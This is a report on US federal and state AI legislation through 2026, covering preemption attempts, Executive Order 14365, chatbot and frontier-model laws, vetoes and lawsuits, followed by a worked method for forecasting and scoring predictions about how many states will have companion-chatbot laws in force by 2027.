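The moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving cars, according to a Public Citizen analysis cited in Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Opposition was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests, because even the moratorium's sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. By November, Republican leaders in the House were considering another attempt, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. On 2 December the majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)).

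President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later. A president can't preempt state law by order, so the order works indirectly. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their federal broadband grants not needed to build networks. The Commerce Department was to list the onerous laws by 11 March 2026. After that deadline, the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department had still not released a list.

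The order named subjects that federal law should leave to the states, including child safety and data centres, and the White House said it would not target laws that protect consumers and children. This protection is weaker than it sounds. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting a company's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes realistic naked images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)).

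The March framework asked Congress to act by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first bipartisan text, a 269-page draft (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

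By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January has to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control that month (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

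Two attempts to attach preemption to a larger bill have failed, and the White House's year-end deadline is almost certain to pass without a law. Counting these as three failures, then adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives the next attempt a 20 percent chance. The election lowers that chance because a law overriding stricter state rules now needs Democratic votes in both chambers. A federal minimum that let states go further would need the signature of a president who has campaigned against state rules. A reasonable estimate is a 10 percent chance that a federal statute will override stricter state laws on frontier models by the end of 2027.

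### One national rule or fifty

The administration mainly argues that differing state rules take money and time to follow. Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (WLF 2026, a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation). He has also said the risk is too great in the race with China. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry, makes the same point about China. Nathan Leamer, who runs its advocacy arm, would accept preemption with no new federal protections, because he thinks fraud and product liability law can deal with harms after they happen (BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*).

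State officials reply that Congress has had years to write rules and has not done so. Legislators told Route Fifty that they feared losing the power to limit AI's worst effects (*Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to preempt state law. States are still open to federal regulation, and in September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

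The dispute is mostly over whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state rules, and the strength of the cost argument depends on how much state laws differ. Frontier model laws differ little, and a developer that complied with Illinois's would already meet most of what California's and New York's require. It would object mainly to the strictest law rather than to the differences between them. Chatbot laws differ more, especially on age checks, but the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill closest to passing, would leave laws protecting minors in place and apply where state laws differ least.

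### Did federal pressure slow the states?

The number of states with a new AI law fell from 39 by July 2025 to 29 by July 2026, partly because four legislatures had no regular session in 2026. If those four states were among the 39, as seems likely, the number among the other 46 fell from 35 (76 percent) to 29 (63 percent). Assuming states act independently, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the underlying rate had not changed. The smaller fall in the number of laws is also within ordinary variation.

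The money at stake does not explain which states held back from passing AI laws. Brennen found that states with a new AI law had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, and states without one had $921 million. Two large states account for this gap, rather than caution among the states with most to lose. California, which has about $1.9 billion, had not passed a law by July but has since done so. Moving it to the other group changes the averages to $780 million for states with a new law and $874 million for states without one. (Brennen's article attaches these last two figures to the wrong groups.) Texas has the largest allocation, about $3.3 billion, and its legislature did not meet. If Texas is also excluded, the states without a new law average about $745 million, less than those with one. Total funding is also a crude measure, since the order threatens only part of it.

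Party control does not distinguish the states that pass AI laws either, since Republican and Democratic trifectas have passed them at similar rates. However, the White House also put direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Such pressure can kill one bill while the state passes others, so a count of states with any AI law would miss its effect.

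The change in the subjects of state laws is better evidence of the order's effect, but only for chatbots, where laws spread quickly after the order exempted child safety. The order also exempted data centres, but the number of state laws on them barely changed, at 28 compared with 27 by the same date in 2025. Earlier laws mostly gave data centres tax breaks, while many of the new ones control their water use, electricity costs or contracts. That shift owes more to household bills than to the order.

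Some evidence points the other way. A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). Illinois passed its frontier model law almost unanimously, even though the order did not exempt laws on that subject.

### A test that could separate the order from the noise

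A better test would compare bills instead of states. A researcher would sort every AI bill since 2023 into exempt and non-exempt subjects, without looking at its outcome, and compare how the two groups' pass rates changed after December 2025. If the rate for non-exempt bills fell from 12 to 8 percent while the rate for exempt bills rose from 12 to 14, the difference-in-differences estimate of the effect would be −6 percentage points, the first change minus the second. With about 600 non-exempt bills a year, a fall from 12 to 8 percent is a little over two standard errors, so the test could detect a large effect but not a modest one.

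Two problems would remain. Exempt bills may have done better because teenagers died after chatbot conversations, rather than because of the order. Child safety bills unrelated to AI could serve as a second comparison, because parents' anger would affect them but the order would not. Legislators may also have dropped non-exempt bills to work on exempt ones. The order would then have helped the exempt bills, and subtracting their gains would overstate how far the non-exempt bills fell.

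Comparing 2027 with 2025 would avoid the problem that some legislatures meet only every other year. If the Commerce Department publishes its list, researchers could also compare the states it names with similar states it leaves out. Until someone runs such a test, forecasters have only the raw gap. If federal pressure caused all of that gap, it would lower a state's chance of passing an AI law by about a sixth. A fair guess is half that reduction for subjects the order did not exempt, and no reduction for child safety.

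### Vetoes and late starting dates

Governors rarely veto bills, but they have vetoed some of the most ambitious AI bills.

| Vetoed bill | Year of veto | What had followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, election deepfakes (two bills) | 2024 | A law in 2026 |
| California, frontier models (SB 1047) | 2024 | A narrower law in 2025 |
| Virginia, broad algorithmic discrimination | 2025 | No broad law |
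| Arizona, companion chatbots | 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Maine, pause on new data centres | 2026 | Too early to tell |

SB 1047 would have required safety assessments, audits and a means of shutting down the largest models (Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). After two of the three older vetoes, a law passed within two years. With the same adjustment as for the federal attempts, the chance of a law within two years of a veto is about 60 percent, and that law will probably require less than the vetoed bill. Fourteen states enacted a chatbot bill in the first half of 2026, and at least one governor, Arizona's, vetoed one. That suggests a starting estimate of about 7 percent for the chance that a governor vetoes a chatbot bill that has passed both chambers.

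A late starting date gives opponents time to delay or replace a law, though it does not stop the law by itself. Colorado's 2024 act was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators moved the date to June 2026, then replaced the act in May with one that starts in January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026), so the original never applied. In October, business groups asked the attorney general for more time to comply with the new act as well (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they applied.

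Connecticut's AI rules take effect in stages. Employers' duties to report AI-related layoffs began in October 2026, chatbot rules start in January 2027, and disclosure rules for hiring tools start in October 2027. The later rules are less likely to take effect on time, because the legislature will meet before they start and could delay or change them.

### Lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over at least three state AI laws. By autumn 2026 it had not won a ruling that any of them was invalid.

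It sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the 2024 discrimination act. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department objected that the act required companies to prevent even unintended differences in outcomes between groups, yet allowed discrimination intended to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May, before the court had ruled on these arguments. The suit may have hurried legislators, but it wasn't the only cause, since they had been trying to rewrite the act since 2024. The equal protection argument also has little bearing on chatbot or frontier model laws, which contain no exception allowing such discrimination.

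xAI argued that Minnesota's nudification ban, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, restricts free speech. On 4 September, a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the free speech argument was likely to succeed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI is appealing that decision and a refusal to block California's law on disclosing training data (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The refusals keep both laws in force for now, but the Minnesota ruling is weak evidence of how a free speech challenge to a chatbot law would end.

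Election deepfake laws have a longer record in court. Courts have permanently blocked two of them, 6 percent of the total, and other states have kept passing such laws.

Forecasting questions about federal lawsuits need careful wording. On 14 June the Associated Press reported no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law to enforce the order. Seven weeks earlier, the Justice Department had joined the Colorado case. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described that step as apparently the first federal attempt to void a state AI law since the order. Both statements can be defended, because the department joined a private suit and its announcement did not mention the task force.

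Industry opponents also work through elections. Leading the Future early on targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier model law and then ran for Congress. A campaign like that is meant to frighten legislators elsewhere. If it works, some bills will never be introduced, and trackers don't count those.

### Are repeals too rare to matter?

The main database of state policy adoptions leaves out repeals, which is reasonable if states rarely repeal laws. A rough way to check this for AI laws is to count law-years, with each state law adding one for every year it has been on the books.

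| Kind of law | Law-years to 2026 | Repealed, expired or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | about 60 | 3 |
| Companion chatbots | about 8 | 0 |
| Frontier models | about 2.5 | 0 |
| Broad algorithmic discrimination | 2 | 1 |

The three election deepfake laws lost are the two that were blocked and Massachusetts's, which expired in 2025, for a loss rate of 5 percent a year. Among the three kinds of law that bind AI companies, only Colorado's has been lost in about 13 law-years. That is 8 percent a year, but with only one loss, the true rate could be below 1 percent or above 40. Bans on police facial recognition also suggest a high rate, since Virginia and New Orleans both loosened theirs within two years.

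A loss rate of 5 percent matters once many states have a law. With 32 election deepfake laws, it removes between one and two a year. At the 2025 adoption rate of 15 percent, the 18 states without a law would add between two and three. The forecast number of states that have ever adopted a law would therefore rise by almost three in a year, but the number with a working law would rise by only about one.

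States usually repeal laws one at a time, whereas a federal statute could disable several on the same day. Preemption therefore needs its own scenario and probability, not an average loss rate. Its effect would also depend on the statute's text. The FRONTIER Act bars "new" obligations, wording that could stop a fourth state from requiring audits while leaving Illinois's audit requirement in place.

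## How is a forecast built and scored, step by step?

Between 11 and 14 states will probably have a companion-chatbot law in force on 31 December 2027. About 18 will probably have enacted one by then, but most laws passed in 2027 are likely to take effect in 2028. Both numbers come from the worked example below.

### Fix the event and its source

The question is how many US states have a statute in force on that date that requires companion-chatbot operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis help. Tobey and colleagues found both duties in all 12 laws they counted by September 2026. In August the Future of Privacy Forum listed 15 states with an enacted chatbot law, because it also counts Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Maine's law requires only the disclosure, so it does not qualify.

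The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker is still the better source to name, because its staff update it weekly, while Tobey and colleagues published a single article. A workable rule is to start from the tracker's list and check each law for the two duties. This also settles some doubtful cases in advance. For example, Michigan's Senate has passed a chatbot bill, SB 760, but the Forum recorded neither a regular disclosure duty nor a duty to detect and respond to self-harm in the version it listed in November. If Michigan enacts that text unchanged, the count should stay the same. Five of the 12 laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation, so the question should also specify that laws covering more than "companion" chatbots count.

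### Count the adopters and the risk set

Twelve states have adopted, which leaves 38. California enacted further chatbot laws in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), and New York did so in October, but both were already among the 12. The calculation assumes that no other state joined before the end of 2026, which a forecaster would check in January.

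All 38 legislatures hold a regular session in 2027, including Texas's and the three others that did not meet in 2026. Without those four, the 2026 rate is 23 percent (10 of 44). A forecast for 2028 would have to exclude them from the risk set again.

### Take three rates from different reference classes

| Case | Reference class | Yearly rate | New laws among 38 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | State laws in general since the 1990s | 5% | 1.9 |
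| Middle | Age verification laws, average | 18% | 6.8 |
| High | Breach notification laws in 2006 | 37% | 14.1 |

The rate for chatbot laws alone is 23 percent, a little above the middle case. It is based on only ten adoptions, so it serves here as a check on the other rates.

The example gives the low case a weight of 25 percent, the middle case 50 percent and the high case 25 percent. These weights are a judgment. The low case gets as much as 25 percent, even after such a fast year, because the rate for age verification laws fell from 19 to 8 percent between 2025 and 2026.

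### Adjust for party control and a ceiling

The next table splits the ten adoptions of 2026 by party control.

| State government | Could act in 2026 | Adopted | Rate | Left for 2027 | Expected in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic trifecta | 14 | 6 | 43% | 8 | 3.4 |
| Republican trifecta | 20 | 4 | 20% | 19 | 3.8 |
| Divided | 10 | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 10 | 23% | 38 | 7.2 |

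Ignoring party gives 38 × 23 percent, or 8.6 new laws. Adjusting for party lowers the forecast by about a sixth because the states most willing to act have mostly done so. The odds of adoption were three times as high in Democratic trifectas as in Republican ones, but that gap probably overstates the real difference between the parties. In the model that DellaVigna and Kim estimated for the 2010s, a gap that size requires one party to embrace a law while the other shuns it, and Republican states have not shunned chatbot laws. Elections in November 2026 have probably moved some states between rows of the table, so the forecaster should redo it once the new governors and legislators take office.

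Some of the 38 may never adopt. The next table uses different ceilings on adoption. For each ceiling, it shows the share of willing states that acted in 2026 and the result of applying that share to the willing states that remain. For simplicity, it counts all 48 states that lacked a law at the start of 2026.

| Ceiling | Willing at the start of 2026 | Share that adopted | Willing and left for 2027 | New laws in 2027 | Total by the end of 2030 |
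|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 states | 48 | 21% | 38 | 7.9 | 35 |
| 40 states | 38 | 26% | 28 | 7.4 | 32 |
| 31 states | 29 | 34% | 19 | 6.6 | 27 |
| 25 states | 23 | 43% | 13 | 5.7 | 24 |

Lowering the ceiling from 50 states to 25 cuts the 2027 forecast by only about two laws, but the total for 2030 by 11. A forecaster who can't estimate the ceiling can therefore still make a reasonable forecast for one year ahead.

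A ceiling of 31 states, the likely limit for age verification laws, also lowers the 2027 forecast by about a sixth. The two adjustments overlap because the states with divided government may be the ones that never adopt a law, so the example applies the reduction only once. The low, middle and high cases become 1.6, 5.7 and 11.7 new laws. Their weighted average is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 5.7 + 0.25 × 11.7 = 6.2, which brings the total to about 18 states with an enacted law.

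### Why a binomial range is too narrow

The binomial formula gives the range of outcomes if each state decides independently. In the middle case, each of the 38 states has a 15 percent chance of adopting, which gives an 89 percent chance of 3 to 9 new laws, or 15 to 21 states in total.

But states do not decide independently, because a single scandal, court ruling or lobbyist's draft can change the odds in all of them at once. The yearly rate for breach notification laws jumped to 45 percent after the ChoicePoint scandal, and no binomial range based on the earlier years would have included that rate.

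Using three cases instead of one allows for shared causes, because the rate is low, middle or high for all 38 states together. The chance of 3 to 9 new laws then falls from 89 percent to about 55 percent. About 90 percent of outcomes fall between 1 and 14 new laws, which would bring the total to between 13 and 26 states.

A formula gives the same result. If the decisions of any two states have a correlation of ρ, the binomial variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of states. For 38 states and a correlation of only 0.07, the factor is about 3.6, so the standard deviation of the total nearly doubles, even though a correlation that small would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two states.

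### From enacted to in force

Of the ten laws that new states enacted in 2026, only Hawaii's was in force by September. The other nine start in 2027. If the laws of 2027 follow the same pattern, most will start in 2028, too late for the question. Adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the count of 1 in 10 gives 2 in 12, or a 17 percent chance that a new law takes effect in the year it is enacted. At that rate, the expected 6.2 new laws add about one state.

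This 17 percent affects the forecast more than any of the choices about rates. If half of the new laws started in the same year, the forecast would rise by two states. Lead times can be short. LaCasse reported on 28 October 2026, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that the governor had signed another chatbot law, which starts on 1 January 2027.

Legislatures may also postpone or repeal some of the 12 existing laws, or courts may block them, so that they are not in force at the end of 2027. Election deepfake laws have been lost at a rate of about 5 percent a year, and the same rate would remove 0.6 of the 12 chatbot laws. The forecast before accounting for any federal action is therefore 12 − 0.6 + 1.0, or a little over 12 states.

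### Add the federal override as a separate scenario

The earlier estimate was a 10 percent chance that a federal statute will override stricter state laws on frontier models by the end of 2027. The chance should be lower for chatbot laws, because the FRONTIER Act and the president's December 2025 order leave child protection to the states. However, a federal children's law could include its own override, and Brennen warns that a child safety law with strong preemption would disrupt the states' recent work. In August 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum listed the KIDS Act, a children's online safety bill with chatbot rules that had passed one chamber of Congress, and a chatbot bill from Senator Ted Cruz that had cleared committee. Both bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

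A 3 percent chance is a reasonable guess. If it happens, the number of chatbot laws in force could fall to nearly zero. Averaging that outcome into the forecast would lower it by about 0.4 of a state, which describes neither future well. It is better to keep it as a separate probability at the bottom of the range:

| States with a law in force on 31 December 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer (including 3% for a federal override) | 8% |
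| 11 | 17% |
| 12 | 34% |
| 13 | 22% |
| 14 | 11% |
| 15 or more | 8% |

The range from 11 to 14 has an 84 percent chance. The table treats the loss of each existing law as a separate event, but a court that found chatbot conversations to be protected speech could block several laws at once, so 8 percent is probably too low for the bottom of the range.

The override would not affect a question about enacted laws, because a state law that federal law overrides usually stays on the books.

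### Test the method on the insurance bulletin

A back-test applies a method to a past case, using only the data available at the time, and compares the forecast with what happened. The NAIC's dated list of adopters makes this possible for its AI bulletin. In the first six months, 12 of 51 jurisdictions adopted it, or 23.5 percent. The naive method assumes that the same share of the remaining jurisdictions will adopt it in each later half-year. For 1 May 2026, almost 29 months (4.8 half-years) after the NAIC's vote, this gives 51 × (1 − 0.765^4.8), or 37 adopters, compared with the actual 25.

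| Months since the vote | Naive forecast from month 6 | Ceiling of 26, fitted afterwards | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| 18 | 28 | 22 | 24 |
| 24 | 34 | 24 | 24 |
| 29 | 37 | 25 | 25 |

The naive forecast was only two adoptions too high at first, and most of its error came after the spread stopped. Its binomial range was also misleading. It predicted 25 more adoptions, with a standard deviation of 3, among the 39 jurisdictions that had not yet adopted in June 2024. The actual number was 13, four standard deviations lower.

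A ceiling of 26 fits the record almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for the method because the ceiling was estimated from that same record. Nobody could have estimated it in June 2024, when the record covered only one half-year.

A fairer test uses only the first 18 months of data. Fitted to those months, the same model would have estimated a ceiling of about 32 and predicted 29 adopters by May 2026. A constant rate fitted to the same months would have predicted 33. Including the ceiling therefore cut the error from eight adopters too many to four. Even this comparison slightly favours the ceiling, because it is easier to think of including one after seeing the spread stop.

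### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill an 80 percent chance:

- The bill passes: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The bill fails: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25 on every question. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and over many questions forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

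Because most bills fail, a forecaster can get a low score from the base rate alone. If 2 percent of bills pass, a forecaster who answers 2 percent every time averages about 0.02 without knowing anything about individual bills. A score is therefore only useful when compared with the score of a simple forecast on the same questions.

To score a forecast of a number, the forecaster turns the range into a series of yes-or-no questions, scores each and adds the scores. The chatbot forecast gives a 92 percent chance of at least 11 states, 75 percent of at least 12, 41 percent of at least 13, 19 percent of at least 14 and 8 percent of at least 15. If the answer is 13, the total is 0.006 + 0.063 + 0.348 + 0.036 + 0.006, or about 0.46. Someone who confused "enacted" with "in force" and predicted exactly 18 would get all five questions from "at least 14" to "at least 18" wrong, for a total of 5.

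### How past forecasts of AI laws have done

People have forecast AI laws on several public sites. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collect probabilities from volunteers, Manifold runs prediction markets with play money, and Polymarket runs them with real money. In a prediction market, the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens serves as an estimate of that event's probability.

California's SB 1047, the 2024 frontier model bill, drew the most interest. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill* (2024) records 519 traders and $554,000 in trades on Polymarket. In the forum discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant asked why the market chance of a veto was near 50 percent when the base rate was 15 percent. Others pointed to Governor Newsom's national ambitions and his ties to technology companies. By September, Manifold's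 *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* showed a 75 percent chance of a veto, and Newsom vetoed the bill. A forecast at the base rate would have scored 0.72, compared with 0.25 for the early market and 0.06 for the later one. Ambitious bills that divide a governor's own supporters belong in a different reference class from ordinary bills.

Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), with 118 forecasters, ended at a 1 percent chance that the bill would become law. That final forecast makes the community look more accurate than it was over the whole life of the question, which Metaculus also scores. On its scale, a constant 50 percent forecast scores 0 and complete certainty in the right answer scores 100. The community scored 19.9, the same as someone who had always given the right answer a 57 percent chance.

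The crowd forecast for RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* closed at 1 percent, and Congress passed no such law in 2025. Both chambers did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The question excluded it because the act regulates publishing rather than AI systems. A looser question about "a federal AI law" might have resolved yes.

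Forecasters also expected the moratorium on state AI laws to fail. Those on Good Judgment Open gave it a 3 percent chance of passing the Senate, and the 100 traders in Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill* (2025) gave the House's ten-year version a 1 percent chance. *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (Tene, 2025) describes the vote that removed it on 1 July 2025. When supporters tried to pass it through the defence bill later that year, LawAI, a research institute, judged the attempt unlikely to succeed, and it failed.

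New York's frontier model law, the RAISE Act, surprised more people. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) opened on 28 November 2025. The crowd's forecast jumped from 31 to 59 percent in a single day, and it scored 0.48 before the jump and 0.17 after it. The governor signed the bill in December.

Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* (2025) stood at 38 percent in November 2025, but it had only six traders, so the price was closer to the result of a small poll than to a market price. By March 2026, it had 13 traders and the price had fallen to 24 percent. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, so the market will almost certainly resolve no.

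| Question | Forecast of "yes" | Size | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 26% (Manifold, September 2024) | not given | No | 0.07 |
| SB 1047 becomes law | 1% (Metaculus, closing) | 118 forecasters | No | below 0.001 |
| Federal law regulating AI in 2025 | 1% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, closing) | not given | No | below 0.001 |
| Senate passes a moratorium in 2025 | 3% (Good Judgment Open) | not given | No | 0.001 |
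| Ten-year moratorium becomes law | 1% (Manifold) | 100 traders | No | below 0.001 |
| RAISE Act becomes law | 59% (Good Judgment Open) | not given | Yes | 0.17 |
| Federal preemption by 3 January 2027 | 38% (Manifold, November 2025) | 6 traders | Almost certainly no | 0.14 |
| Federal preemption by 3 January 2027 | 24% (Manifold, March 2026) | 13 traders | Almost certainly no | 0.06 |

The best scores in the table are for forecasts made at or near the end of a question, when the news had mostly settled the answer. The few early forecasts are the useful ones for planning.

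Forecasts that don't include a probability can't be scored. In its report for 2025, Brennen's centre at New York University predicted that companion chatbots would be the most active area of state AI law in 2026. This was correct, with 14 laws from more than 100 bills, but it is only one prediction, and the centre gave no probability for it.

State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* covers a prediction that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump's December 2025 order does not ban anything. The prediction is correct only if both events happen. If each had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 25 percent.

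### Models that predict whether a bill passes

Computer models can estimate a bill's chance of becoming law from its text, its sponsors and the rules of its legislature. John Nay's 2017 study covered nearly 70,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513 became law. A model that always predicted failure would have been right about 96 percent of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure for this task. Nay trained his models on earlier Congresses and tested them on the next one. Information such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party predicted outcomes better than the text of a newly introduced bill did, but worse than the text of its latest version. Using both kinds of information worked best.

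In 2018 Vlad Eidelman, Anastassia Kornilova and Daniel Argyle applied similar methods to more than a million state bills to predict which would reach a floor vote or other floor action. Their models improved accuracy by an average of 18 percent over simple baselines for each state.

These models apply only to existing bills, and most of the chatbot bills of 2027 do not exist yet. They also estimate the chance that each bill passes, while the chatbot forecast needs a chance for each state. The Future of Privacy Forum counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, an average of more than three per state. If a state has three bills that each have a 10 percent chance, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. If all three depend on the same committee chair, the chance could be close to 10 percent. Bill models are most useful from about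 February, when legislators have introduced most of the year's bills. The forecaster can then replace the general rate for each state with an estimate based on its actual bills.

Language models can also make forecasts directly. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news and then estimated probabilities, and tested it on 914 questions from forecasting sites. Its average Brier score was 0.179, worse than the human crowd's 0.149. Language models have improved greatly since then, so that gap is out of date. The questions also covered many subjects, so the result does not measure skill at forecasting legislation. A test on past laws has to use laws that passed after the model's training data end, because otherwise the answer may be in the training data.

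### How many questions separate skill from luck?

Suppose an event has a true probability of p. One forecaster gives exactly p and a rival is off by d. On average, the accurate forecaster's Brier score is lower by d². On a single question the difference varies much more, with a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). The accurate forecaster's lead therefore reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck, after about

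16p(1 − p) / d²

questions. If p is 70 percent and the rival always gives 50 percent, that is 84 questions. If the rival gives 60 percent, it is 336. Even then, the better forecaster passes the threshold only about half the time. To pass it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many questions, or about 660 when the rival is off by 10 points.

The table of past forecasts covers only six questions, two of them about the same moratorium, so one surprising outcome can decide a comparison. A forecaster who gave 5 percent to each of the five resolved questions would have averaged 0.18, almost all of it from the RAISE Act.

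A forecaster can get more questions by asking about each state separately, such as whether Ohio or Texas will enact a chatbot law in 2027. That gives 38 questions for one kind of law in one year. But states' decisions are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.07 the 38 questions contain only about as much information as 11 independent ones. At that rate, it would take almost eight years to collect the equivalent of 84 independent questions. Forecasting several unrelated kinds of law each year, and saving the date and probability of every forecast, would shorten that time.
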